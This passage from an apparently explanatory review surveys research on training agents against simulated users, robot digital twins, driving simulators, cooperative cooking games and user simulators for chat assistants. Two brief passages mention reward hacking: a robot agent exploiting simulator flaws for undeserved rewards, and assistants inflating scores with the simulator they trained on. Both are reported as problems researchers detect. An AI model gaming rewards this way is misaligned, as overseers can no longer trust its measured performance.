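| K = 5, unfiltered | 55 | 71 | 81 |
| K = 5, filtered | 75 | 68 | 72 |
| K = 10, unfiltered | 57 | 55 | 48 |
| K = 10, filtered | 63 | 70 | 67 |
| K = 10, filter never trained | 71 | 84 | 74 |

With K = 10, the filter prevented the decline. With K = 5, it gave a large early advantage, but by epoch 300 the filtered agent was behind both the unfiltered agent and the one without planning. Su and colleagues describe their method as significantly better than Deep Dyna-Q, but the results from the first 100 epochs support this claim better than those from the last 100.

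The last row is harder to explain because an untrained discriminator, which cannot distinguish realistic conversations from unrealistic ones, produced better agents with K = 10 than the trained one did at all three points. These results also come from three runs with 50 test conversations each, so the difference may be due to chance, but they leave it unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing unrealistic conversations.

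In a harder version of the task, Su and colleagues began with a small set of acts and simple user goals, then added more every 20 epochs until the agent faced the full task after epoch 130. The filtered agent learned faster than an ordinary DQN with five times as much real experience. Su and colleagues suggest that practice with the user model helped the agent explore the new acts.

### Deciding when to return to the real user

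The filter selects simulated conversations but leaves their number fixed. Wu and colleagues let the number vary, using a network they call a switcher. After each real conversation, their agent goes through the following steps:

1. It chooses a user goal to practise.
2. It holds a simulated conversation with that goal.
3. The switcher scores every turn by how real it looks, given the turns before it, and averages the scores.
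4. If the average is above a threshold, the agent practises again. If it is below, the agent stops and returns to the real user.

The switcher evaluates single turns because a small dataset has about ten times as many turns as conversations, which gives it more training examples. It still needs some hand-tuning, since the threshold follows a schedule that depends on the epoch.

Deep Dyna-Q draws user goals with equal probability, even if the agent has already mastered some of them. Wu and colleagues instead divide the goals into k categories and test the agent regularly on each. If the agent has failed a share f_i of its n_i tests in category i, and N is the total number of tests, the program draws a random number for each category,

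p_i from a normal distribution with mean f_i and variance √(k ln N / n_i),

and practises the category with the highest number. The method favours goals that the agent often fails and goals with few tests, whose true failure rate might be high.

With the experiment's 128 categories and five initial tests in each, the variance is about 12.9 (a standard deviation of 3.6). Failure rates can differ by at most 1, so the first choices are close to random. The preference for difficult goals grows as tests accumulate. Active choice did better than choosing all goals with equal probability throughout training, especially in the first 100 epochs.

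The complete method succeeded in 52% of test conversations at epoch 100, 85% at epoch 200 and 78% at epoch 300. The 85% is the highest result in the paper's table, above the 79% of a DQN with five times as many real conversations. However, the agent started more slowly than Deep Dyna-Q with K = 5, and by epoch 300 it was only about one point ahead of the agent without planning. With 150 test conversations per result, its eight-point lead over Deep Dyna-Q at epoch 200 could be due to chance. The switcher's clearest benefit was avoiding the collapse seen with K = 10 and K = 20.

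Wu and colleagues also compared agents after equal numbers of training conversations, counting real and simulated ones alike. Deep Dyna-Q with K = 5 did worse than a DQN trained only on real conversations. Simulated conversations were useful when added to real ones, but less useful than the same number of real ones.

### Tests with people

Both follow-up papers tested their agents on people, who did not know which agent they were talking to. As in the original experiment, participants received a goal and could give up at any time. Su and colleagues tested agents from epoch 100, and the filtered agent did significantly better than Deep Dyna-Q and the DQN. It also performed best in the harder version of the task, both before and after it faced the full range of goals. Wu and colleagues tested agents from epoch 150, and the agent with the switcher performed best. Participants abandoned the DQN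 more often because its conversations went on too long.

These tests show that the advantage seen with a simulated user also held with people at those stages of training. Wu and colleagues chose epoch 150 because they wanted to study agents with little real experience. Epoch 100 was also favourable to the filtered agent, which led the DQN by 30 points with the simulated user at that stage but trailed it by epoch 300. Neither paper tested agents from epoch 300 on people.

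In these two papers, people took part only in testing the agents. During training, the user was a program with fixed rules, and the agent's user model learned to imitate that program. Such runs can compare training methods cheaply, but they can't establish how many conversations a model needs to imitate human users, who vary more. They also can't show whether the user model updates fast enough to track users who change their behaviour in response to the agent, because the program never did.

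### Later versions

In *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) limited the number of real conversations available for training. One component of their system divides this budget among the stages of training, another decides at each step whether to use real or simulated experience, and a third chooses the user goals. They reported significantly higher success rates than earlier methods achieved on the same budget, with both simulated and real users. *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) continues work on the original design and concentrates on exploration, which Peng and colleagues had left as an open problem.

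*Dyna-Think* (2025) extends the idea to agents built on language models. A single language model predicts the effects of its actions as part of its reasoning, instead of relying on a separately trained world model. This improved performance more than training the policy alone or adding a separate Dyna-style world model. Agents with more accurate predictions also performed better. The comparison concerns models of the environment in general, so it does not settle whether an agent that talks to people should keep a separate model of them.

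Many current systems for training conversational agents use an external simulator instead. Li and colleagues describe UserRL, a collection of training environments in which language models play users who need help planning a trip, have to clarify what they want or are open to persuasion. Such simulators produce full sentences and need no recordings from the service in question. But continual correction with new conversations was the feature that mattered most in the Deep Dyna-Q experiments, and these simulators lack it unless their makers provide it.

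### Health advice for simulated people

In *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation*, Chatterjee and Avazov (2026) trained agents without any real data. The agents gave daily health advice to between 25 and 200 invented people for a simulated year. A program generated each person's age, weight, habits and willingness to follow advice. Every day, the agent chose one of eight recommendations, such as walking for 30 minutes or going to bed early. The simulated person might ignore it, misreport the result, slip back into old habits or drop out for a while.

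Chatterjee and Avazov compared five learning methods. The simplest learned only which recommendation worked best on average, regardless of the person's condition. The most elaborate, a DQN, received 26 facts about the person and their surroundings. With 200 people, the average reward was −15.65 for the simplest method and −15.13 for the DQN. None of the reported comparisons between the DQN and the other methods was statistically significant.

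The assumptions about people had a much larger effect. In a separate experiment with the DQN, removing the gradual return to old habits raised the average reward from −11.2 to 8.6. This increase of almost 20 points is nearly forty times the difference between the best and worst methods in the comparison with 200 people. Assuming that everyone always follows the advice raised the reward by 8.9 points, although a second table in the paper lists this change as a moderate decrease. The study contains no data on how quickly real people return to old habits.

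Chatterjee and Avazov ran statistical checks on their simulated population. They confirmed, for example, that ages followed the intended distribution and that non-smokers were more active than smokers. But the program's rules produced those patterns, so the checks show that the program worked as designed, not that it resembles a real population. Chatterjee and Avazov acknowledge that the results are no substitute for clinical validation, and plan to calibrate the simulator with records of real behaviour. Their companion paper, *Digital twin framework for personalized behavioral health optimization* (2026), focused on Q-learning, one of the same five methods, and again found no significant differences in reward on simulated people.

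## Trials on physical robots and in driving

A robot arm can make only one attempt at a time, and someone usually has to watch it and take over when it goes wrong. Trials on real arms can therefore measure how much machine time and human attention simulated practice saves.

### A twin made from a phone video

In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on four tasks: putting a banana on a plate, inserting a hexagonal block into a slot, inserting a block with three columns, and wiping a pattern off a whiteboard. The two insertions allow at most 2 millimetres of error. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements.

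In a preliminary block-insertion experiment, Xu and colleagues showed why training only on the physical robot can fail. They gave the policy 30 human demonstrations, all in one part of the workspace. After behavioural cloning, the policy never succeeded outside that region. Two hours of reinforcement learning outside it did not help, because the arm rarely completed the task and so rarely received a reward. When a person stepped in to correct the arm, the success rate inside the region passed 90% in about 45 minutes, but learning outside it remained slow and unstable.

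The digital twin is built from a one-minute phone video of the robot and its surroundings. Software turns the video into a 3D scene in about 10 minutes, reconstructs the object in 5 seconds, aligns the scene with the real robot in 3 minutes and finds a suitable grip in 15 seconds. The twin copies shapes and appearance but little of the physics. It moves objects along prescribed paths, with simplified rules to prevent collisions, instead of calculating the forces on them. It is a twin only in the loose sense because it comes from a single recording.

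Xu and colleagues used the twin in three stages and tested each on the hexagonal block. In the first stage, a program generated extra demonstrations by changing where the object starts and ends, then planning a new movement or adapting a human one to fit. The policy learned from these and the 30 real demonstrations. The table shows its success rate before any reinforcement learning.

| Twin demonstrations inside / outside the region | Success inside | Success outside |
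|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 30 / 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 / 30 | 80% | 40% |
| 30 / 60 | 70% | 70% |

In the second stage, the policy runs in many copies of the twin at once, and the rollouts are stored in the memory it will learn from on the real robot. The value function needs examples of trial and error, but demonstrations show only smooth successes. Without these rollouts, training on the real robot took 5,000 steps and ended at 90% success. With 20 successful rollouts, it took 3,500 steps and ended at 100%. With 40 failed rollouts added to those 20, it took 7,000 steps and ended at 70%, worse than with no rollouts at all. Xu and colleagues suggest that failures in the twin were random and unlike those on the real robot. The twin's missing physics may be one reason, since real insertions often failed when friction knocked the block out of position.

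The third stage decides where a person should help. The program runs the current policy in the twin from many object positions and selects

S_target = { s₀ : SR(s₀) < τ },

where s₀ is a starting position, SR(s₀) is the policy's success rate from there, and τ is a chosen threshold. Real training then starts mostly from these difficult positions, and a person takes over the arm when necessary. With this guidance, the policy reached 100% success after about 4,000 steps, or 14 minutes. Without it, training was slower from the same starting point.

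For this purpose, the twin only has to rank the positions correctly. Xu and colleagues checked the ranking by running one policy five times from each part of the workspace, both in the twin and on the robot. The success rates differed, but positions that were difficult in the twin were generally difficult on the robot too. Five attempts give only a rough success rate for each position, and the comparison uses two maps without a statistical measure of agreement.

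Across the four tasks, training on the real robot took about 20 minutes on average, at least 30% less than with earlier methods. Training time was measured until the arm had succeeded ten times in a row without help. In later tests inside and outside the demonstrated region, the average success rate was 95%. The trained policy also handled clutter and changed lighting much better than one trained only on demonstrations.

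To assess human effort, Xu and colleagues mainly compared TwinRL with HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot while it learns on the real machine. They measured the share of steps that required human help on the hexagonal block. With HIL-SERL, this share was about 80% after 2,000 steps and stayed fairly high for much of the training, while with TwinRL it started lower and fell to almost zero much sooner.

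This is good evidence that the twin reduced supervision on that task, but it does not show the total saving. Xu and colleagues report intervention rates for only one of the four tasks, do not total the minutes of human help, and tested HIL-SERL only inside the demonstrated region. The 20 minutes also exclude the time spent recording the demonstrations, building the twin and training in it.

### A twin that previews each movement

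A twin made from one video becomes outdated when somebody moves the furniture. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) used a camera to keep the twin current. An image-recognition program locates the goal and any obstacles, and their positions and sizes update a physics simulation. The simulation also sends commands to the real arm, so it is a twin in the strict sense.

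The arm has to reach a cube without touching an obstacle. Each attempt goes through the following steps:

1. The virtual arm tries the task first, which takes one or two seconds.
2. If it reaches the goal safely, the program sends the same joint commands to the real arm.
3. If it fails, an operator can demonstrate a route with a virtual-reality controller, and reinforcement learning resumes in the simulation from the original policy.
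4. The real arm moves only after the retrained policy has succeeded in the simulation.

In the main test, Sun and colleagues replaced a small obstacle with a larger one, and the policy began to collide with it. The original training took about 1.03 million simulated steps, and retraining took another 150,000, about 15% as many. Each retraining run took about two hours, with four runs sharing a graphics card.

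They also looked for a way to use imperfect demonstrations. A common method penalises the policy for departing from what the person did, which can hold it back if the person did badly. Sun and colleagues instead train a separate clone of the demonstrator and use it only when estimating the value of the next state:

V = 0.8 × max(V_RL, V_clone) + 0.2 × min(V_RL, V_clone).

V_RL is the estimated value if the learning policy acts next, and V_clone is the estimated value if the clone does. The clone can therefore guide learning without forcing the policy to copy it.

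After retraining with human demonstrations that reached the goal, both versions of this method succeeded in 100% of test attempts, compared with 33% and 50% for two methods with an imitation penalty. With demonstrations that stopped short of the goal, both versions succeeded in 83% to 100% of attempts, and the other two methods in 0% to 17%. However, plain reinforcement learning without demonstrations also succeeded in 100% of attempts.

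The demonstrations mainly made learning faster. In the runs that reached a stable 90% success rate, they reduced the average number of steps from about 119,000 to between 89,000 and 95,000, saving roughly 20 minutes of computing. But the one operator in the study needed 35 minutes and 230 attempts to record ten acceptable demonstrations, so in this scene recording them took more time than it saved.

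Demonstrations mattered more in some of the harder scenes, where a script provided them instead of a person. With an extra pillar in the way, plain reinforcement learning never succeeded in the final tests, while the method with the separate clone succeeded 83% of the time. With a tall box, both succeeded 17% of the time, while a method with an imitation penalty succeeded 100% of the time. With a different goal position, plain reinforcement learning and the method with the clone both succeeded 67% of the time.

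All these success rates come from the simulation. The real arm appears only in a video of the task before and after retraining, so they measure how well the policy adapted to the twin, not how often it worked in the physical workspace. The preview can also miss dangers that the twin does not contain. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an obstacle might be outside the camera's view, or move between the virtual attempt and the real one.

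### How many twins keep up with reality

Liu and David's survey of 22 studies, which covers literature up to June 2024, suggests how common such updating is. Most of the studies concern networks, robots or vehicles. Two concern manufacturing, and there is one each on energy, cities and agriculture. Nineteen of the systems are full digital twins, but their two-way links do not always keep the simulator up to date. Eleven of the 22 studies update it automatically, two do so on demand, and nine never do, including seven whose systems Liu and David's tables classify as full digital twins.

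On-demand updating is useful when the agent reaches a situation that the simulator has little data on. In one of the network studies, an update request makes the system collect new data from the real network. This directs real trials to the gaps in the model, much as TwinRL directs human help to the difficult positions.

In a robotics study by Matulis and colleagues, human observers watched the agent train in a virtual environment and intervened when it exploited flaws to earn rewards it did not deserve. The survey counts the ways engineers build twins but doesn't compare how well the trained agents later performed on real systems, so it doesn't show how much the twins help.

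### Why a simulated road needs simulated drivers

A robot arm can practise with stationary objects, but a driving simulation must include other drivers who react to the car. *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Vinitsky and Cornelisse, 2024) explains why the usual ways of simulating those drivers are inadequate. Recorded drivers follow their original paths even if the simulated car pulls out in front of them. Rule-based drivers can react, but often get stuck in complicated situations. Policies that only imitate human driving crash often, because they drift into situations missing from the recordings they were trained on.

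Another possibility is self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars and learn together. The resulting policy can drive skilfully without driving like a person. Nothing in self-play favours the side of the road that people use, and the cars may drive very close together because the policy has adapted to the reactions of its own copies.

Vinitsky and Cornelisse combine self-play with imitation. They first clone the behaviour in 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings. During self-play, each policy π then maximises the expected value of

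Σₜ [ γᵗrₜ − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_clone) ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, which is 1 for reaching the destination. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's choice of actions and the clone's, and λ sets the penalty for departing from the clone. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty, but here the aim is to produce a driver whose habits a self-driving car could usefully learn to deal with.

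The 30 minutes come entirely from the autonomous vehicles that made the recordings, because their positions were recorded more accurately than those of the cars around them. Vinitsky and Cornelisse describe the data as human driving, but don't say whether a person or the software was in control.

When the policy trained by self-play with the penalty controlled every car, 93% of cars reached their destinations and 3% collided with another vehicle. The policy trained without the penalty did almost as well, with a collision rate of 4%. When each policy controlled a single car among recorded traffic, the collision rate rose by 7 percentage points with the penalty and by more than 20 without it. In scenes where the car's path crossed at least one other, the policy trained without the penalty collided 40% to 65% of the time.

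The penalty also brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to the recorded ones, while reducing the share that reached their destinations by only about one percentage point. The trained policy did not copy every fault in the data. Its cars went off the simulated road 2% to 4% of the time, compared with more than 12% when the recorded actions were replayed.

These results are promising for simulated traffic, but the study included no live drivers or real cars, and it is not peer-reviewed. Recorded traffic cannot brake as people can, so some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on a real road. A 3% collision rate is very high for scenes that last less than ten seconds, and Vinitsky and Cornelisse acknowledge that their simulated drivers are not yet at human level.

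### Waymo's simulated world

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, trains its driving software in simulation and uses it on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner one, Waymo trains the software with reinforcement learning in a simulator, and a learned model called the Critic evaluates its driving, much as a reward model would.

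In Waymo's outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real journeys, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. It then tests the changes in simulation and releases the new version only after a safety review. Waymo also states that no amount of simulation can reproduce every situation that arises when its software controls a real car.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated surroundings for its driving software. The company built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for creating interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, which are laser distance measurements.

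Engineers can change how the Waymo car drives in the model, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it originally gave way. They can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words, such as a street in fog or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo says that long scenes are harder to keep stable, and that a more efficient version of the model can simulate them with much less computing.

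According to the announcement, the model prepares the software for rare events and tests its safety more strictly. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also reports that Waymo is using Genie 3 for training on unusual situations. But the company has not reported how much the model improves its driving, or how closely the simulated road users' reactions match those of real people. Simulations of rare events are also the hardest to check, because there are few real recordings of events such as a tornado, or an elephant seen by lidar, to compare them with.

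Waymo claimed in 2025 that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Even if independent tests confirmed that figure, it would not show how much simulation contributed, because the system has also learned from well over 100 million miles of autonomous driving and has a separate onboard check on planned paths.

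## Trials with real people of agents trained on simulated ones

Researchers can measure what a simulator contributes by training several agents with different simulated people and then having real people work with each agent. If the agents have the same design and task, any difference in how well they work with real people should come from the simulated people they trained with. Many of these trials use a two-player cooking game, and a 2026 trial applies the same idea to a chat assistant.

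### A cooking game for two

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move, wait or use whatever is in front of them. The game has five kitchen layouts. In one, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can make and serve a soup alone.

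Self-play, the method behind Vinitsky and Cornelisse's simulated drivers, has also produced agents that beat human experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that cooperation is different because a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas in a contest, an agent that has prepared for its opponent's best reply can only benefit from a mistake. In their example, an agent makes a choice that is worth 8 points if its partner follows up well, but the partner chooses badly and the team gets 1 point, the lowest possible score.

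Carroll and colleagues instead let the agent practise with a behavioural clone of human players. For each kitchen they collected between 12 and 17 usable games between two people, each about 1,200 steps long. They used half of these games, only six to nine per kitchen, to train the practice clone, and the other half to train a second clone that played the human in simulated tests. To compensate for having so little data, they gave the practice clone hand-picked facts, such as the position of the nearest onion. They also made it move at random whenever it had been stuck for three steps.

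The agent then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a kitchen whose transition function included the clone's behaviour. It started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

In the trial with people, 60 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained with the clone, one by self-play, and one in a population of agents that learn together. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it scored significantly more with a person than two people had scored together.

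The self-play agents had habits that people did not share. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to adapt its route to the person's.

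The agent trained with human data had a smaller lead with people than with the second clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which mainly helps the agents with odd habits. The clones never adapt, so the simulated test exaggerated the benefit of training with human data, and the agent had no chance to learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

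The results depended on the quality of the clone. In two kitchens the clones played much worse than people, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the agent did less well there. They also tested a planning program that computes nearly optimal moves from a model of its partner. In simulation, it did well when the model was an exact copy of the partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used one clone as its model and played with the other.

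A clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it may help only because it exposes the learning agent to more situations, and not because it plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely but could not rule it out. If it were true, a varied set of artificial partners should work just as well, with no need to record people.

### Varied partners without human data

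*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) tested a method of this kind called fictitious co-play (FCP). Several agents first learn by self-play from different random starting points, and the program saves copies of each at various stages of training. A new agent then practises with all the saved copies. The different starting points produce partners with different habits, and the early copies provide partners who play badly. Roboticists similarly vary the friction in a simulator so that the policy does not depend on one value.

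With human partners, the FCP agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a behavioural clone, and people strongly preferred it. Training with a varied set of artificial partners can therefore work better than training with a clone made from human data. A set of different clones, or a clone trained on more games, might do better still.

FCP's partners differ in habits and skill, but they all learned to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* explains why the shared score matters.

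This 2023 paper describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. All of FCP's training partners therefore made onion soup. When a person who disliked onions tried to make tomato soup, the FCP agent spoiled it. The paper proposes adding training partners with preferences that the official score does not reward. A booking assistant could fail in the same way if every simulated customer wanted the earliest free table.

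Another method, CoMeDi, makes partners differ by training each new one to score badly with the existing ones, with a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage the game. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). The study also found that people follow several conventions, and that the one learned by self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

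Artificial partners can also reduce the amount of human data that a clone needs. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) assume that people's play is closer to optimal than to random, so they start the clone's network from a trained self-play agent instead of random weights. The clone then only has to learn from human games how people depart from good play. In tests with simulated humans across many kitchens, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, and those trained with the improved clones did best. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a related method that trains a generative model first on artificial partners and then on a limited amount of human play.

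### Varied kitchens as well

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Almost all of them train and test the agent in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues' method, CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play), varies both the kitchens and the partners.

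Six agents first learn by self-play in a large number of randomly generated kitchens. Copies from early, middle and late in their training make up a set of 18 partners. The final agent π then trains to maximise

E[ S(π, π_p; m) ] − λL,

where S is the team's score with partner π_p in kitchen m, and E averages over random choices of both. L is the agent's error in predicting the next state, and λ sets how much that error counts. Because the next state depends partly on the partner's move, the agent has to learn to anticipate the partner.

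In the trial, 73 people were each assigned to one of two kitchens and played a short game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, including FCP and CoMeDi. Participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other agents had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

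The fifth comparison method, CEC, had trained by self-play in varied kitchens but without varied partners. CECP's lead over CEC suggests that the varied partners, the prediction task or both helped it work with people, but the trial did not test the two separately. CECP's partners were no more varied than those of FCP or CoMeDi. On a measure of how much partners' choices differ, where 0 means identical behaviour, CECP's partners averaged 0.30, FCP's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP's lead over those two methods therefore probably comes from the varied kitchens and the prediction task.

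Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training in many kitchens might make self-play more suitable for human partners, and these results support this. However, none of the six agents had trained with a behavioural clone, so the trial does not show whether human data would have improved CECP further. The method also requires a very fast simulator, since each agent trained for 3 billion steps.

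Self-play can produce useful cooking agents because the game's rules and score already define the task. It is less suited to producing simulated restaurant customers, because a booking system's rules don't determine what a customer wants or how they would write it. Simulated customers have to be based on data about people or on a model that has learned from human text.

### A virtual shop

*Virtual-Taobao* (2018) describes an early attempt to base simulated customers on data. The researchers wanted to improve product search on Taobao, an Alibaba-owned site that is one of the largest online shopping platforms. They built a simulated shop from the records of hundreds of millions of customers instead of experimenting on real shoppers.

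A generative adversarial network in the simulator generates the customers. An added constraint keeps their mix close to that of the real customers. Another part of the simulator learns how customers respond to search results. It imitates the customers and the platform's own search policy at the same time, since the records contain the actions of both.

The search agent then trained entirely in the simulated shop. According to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent receives 88 numbers describing a customer and outputs 27 numbers between −1 and 1 that represent what to recommend. To limit over-fitting to the simulator, the method constrains the norm (overall size) of the output. This probably keeps the policy close to the recorded data, as Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play does.

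Policies trained in the simulated shop did significantly better with real customers than policies trained by traditional supervised learning. This is early evidence that an agent can learn from simulated customers and then serve real ones well. The comparison did not include an agent trained on live customers, so it does not show how much performance was lost by training in simulation.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises the simulator for having the agent recommend a list of numbers instead of actual products, and for not letting its recommendations affect what the customer does in the next round. If the second criticism is right, an agent could not learn from this simulator that a poor first page of results makes customers less patient with the next one.

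### Four simulated chat users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) simulates users of a general chat assistant.

 They trained copies of the same assistant with different user simulators, keeping the judges and the learning algorithm the same.

The simulators draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. The simulator receives this summary, but the assistant has to work out the user's aim from the messages, as it would with a real person.

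All four simulators use the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| RPuser1 | role-playing model | role-playing model |
| RPuser2 | real user | role-playing model |
| RPuser3 | real user | role-playing model with varied personas |
| SFTuser | real user | fine-tuned model |

Making a role-playing simulator mostly means writing instructions that tell the model it is a human user who makes little effort, starts with vague requests, has personal preferences and occasionally makes mistakes. Before each message, the model summarises the assistant's current answer and writes down what a user might think of it. RPuser3 also draws a persona at random for each conversation. One persona is impatient, another asks about things the assistant cannot know, and a third makes a typing error in about one word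 in five.

Suh and colleagues made the fine-tuned simulator by training the model on 268,636 English conversations. It takes the whole conversation as input but learns to predict only the user's messages and when the user ends the conversation. This approach follows an earlier model, UserLM. Li and colleagues describe the technique as flipping the roles in a dialogue, and report that UserLM's makers applied it to 384,000 existing conversations.

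### How the assistants trained

The assistant that people later tested was trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. During training, it held conversations of up to five rounds with its simulator, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat. Two other language models, given the summary of what the user wanted, then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The average of their scores was the reward.

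The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. The assistant holds five conversations from the same starting point, with rewards r₁ to r₅. In the usual form of the algorithm, the advantage of conversation i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards).

If the rewards are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 10, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.67. The best conversation has an advantage of about 1.8, and the worst about −1.2. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely. With RPuser3, all five conversations use the same persona, so the assistant does not get a lower score just for meeting an impatient user.

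Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations over about three days. In the later trial, people took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that speed, 100,000 conversations with five messages each would take people nearly 11,000 hours, or about $160,000 at the trial's pay rate of $15 an hour. Simulation saved much of that time, although the fine-tuned simulator still depended on conversations that people had already written for their own purposes.

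### What people preferred

The trial had 283 participants from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research volunteers. Each was assigned a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and chose a topic from a list. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there for at least five rounds.

People compared three assistants: the original, one trained with RPuser1 and one trained with SFTuser. Ties counted as half a win.

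| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RPuser1-trained against original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| SFTuser-trained against original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| SFTuser-trained against RPuser1-trained | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward considerably but produced no detectable improvement for people, though the interval allows for a small one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but moderate improvement. A win rate of 58.1% corresponds to a lead of about 57 points on the scale used for chess ratings.

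Participants often described the SFTuser-trained assistant's replies as personal and attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long or too literary. They praised the RPuser1-trained assistant for complete, well-structured drafts but often found it stiff. Some preferred the original assistant because it was brief.

The two simulators differed in more than fine-tuning. Conversations with SFTuser began with a real user's message, unlike those with RPuser1, so part of the benefit may come from the real opening messages. RPuser2 and RPuser3 would have been a fairer comparison because they also use real openings, but people did not test the assistants trained with them.

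The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once. When they repeated the training with a smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters, the four simulators ranked in the same order in automated tests, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

### Personas, simulator size and type of task

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators using WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation. These models were not used in training, which reduces the risk that an assistant scores well only because it was trained to satisfy the same judges.

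| Assistant | Win rate against the original | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 51.1% |
| Trained with RPuser1 | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Trained with RPuser2 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Trained with RPuser3 | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Trained with SFTuser | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The SFTuser-trained assistant also beat the RPuser2-trained one in 60.0% of direct comparisons. Since both simulators use real opening messages, this suggests that fine-tuning the simulator itself helped.

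Suh and colleagues conclude that personas and other ways of making role-playing more realistic help but do not close the gap. The evidence is stronger for real opening messages than for personas. The RPuser2-trained assistant won 55.2% of comparisons with the RPuser1-trained one. The assistant trained with personas added won only 51.0% against the RPuser2-trained one, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

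A more capable role-playing model did not help much either. With the newer and larger Qwen3-32B playing the user, the assistant's win rate against the original was 63.3%, not significantly better than the 61.3% with RPuser3. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently, but that this does not make it more like a typical user.

Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% against the original, so nearly all of the improvement came from the step to 32 billion. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' words more accurately, which may explain why the assistants trained with them did better.

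The type of task also mattered. The SFTuser-trained assistant met about 13 percentage points more of the requirements than the RPuser1-trained one in creative writing, 12 more in role-play and 10 more in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Success in those subjects depends mostly on finding a correct answer, and practice with simulated users did little to improve the assistant's problem-solving. The trial with people used only writing tasks, partly to avoid collecting personal information, so its results probably overstate the benefit for an average chat.

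### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Model exploitation can inflate an assistant's score with the simulator it trained with. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier studies that trained assistants with role-playing models, including UserRL, could not detect this because they evaluated each assistant with the same model. Suh and colleagues therefore also tested each assistant with the other simulators and with SFTuser2, which they had fine-tuned on later conversations with other OpenAI models and had not used to train any assistant.

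The table shows how many points each assistant gained over the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained with | Tested with RPuser1 | Tested with SFTuser | Tested with SFTuser2 |
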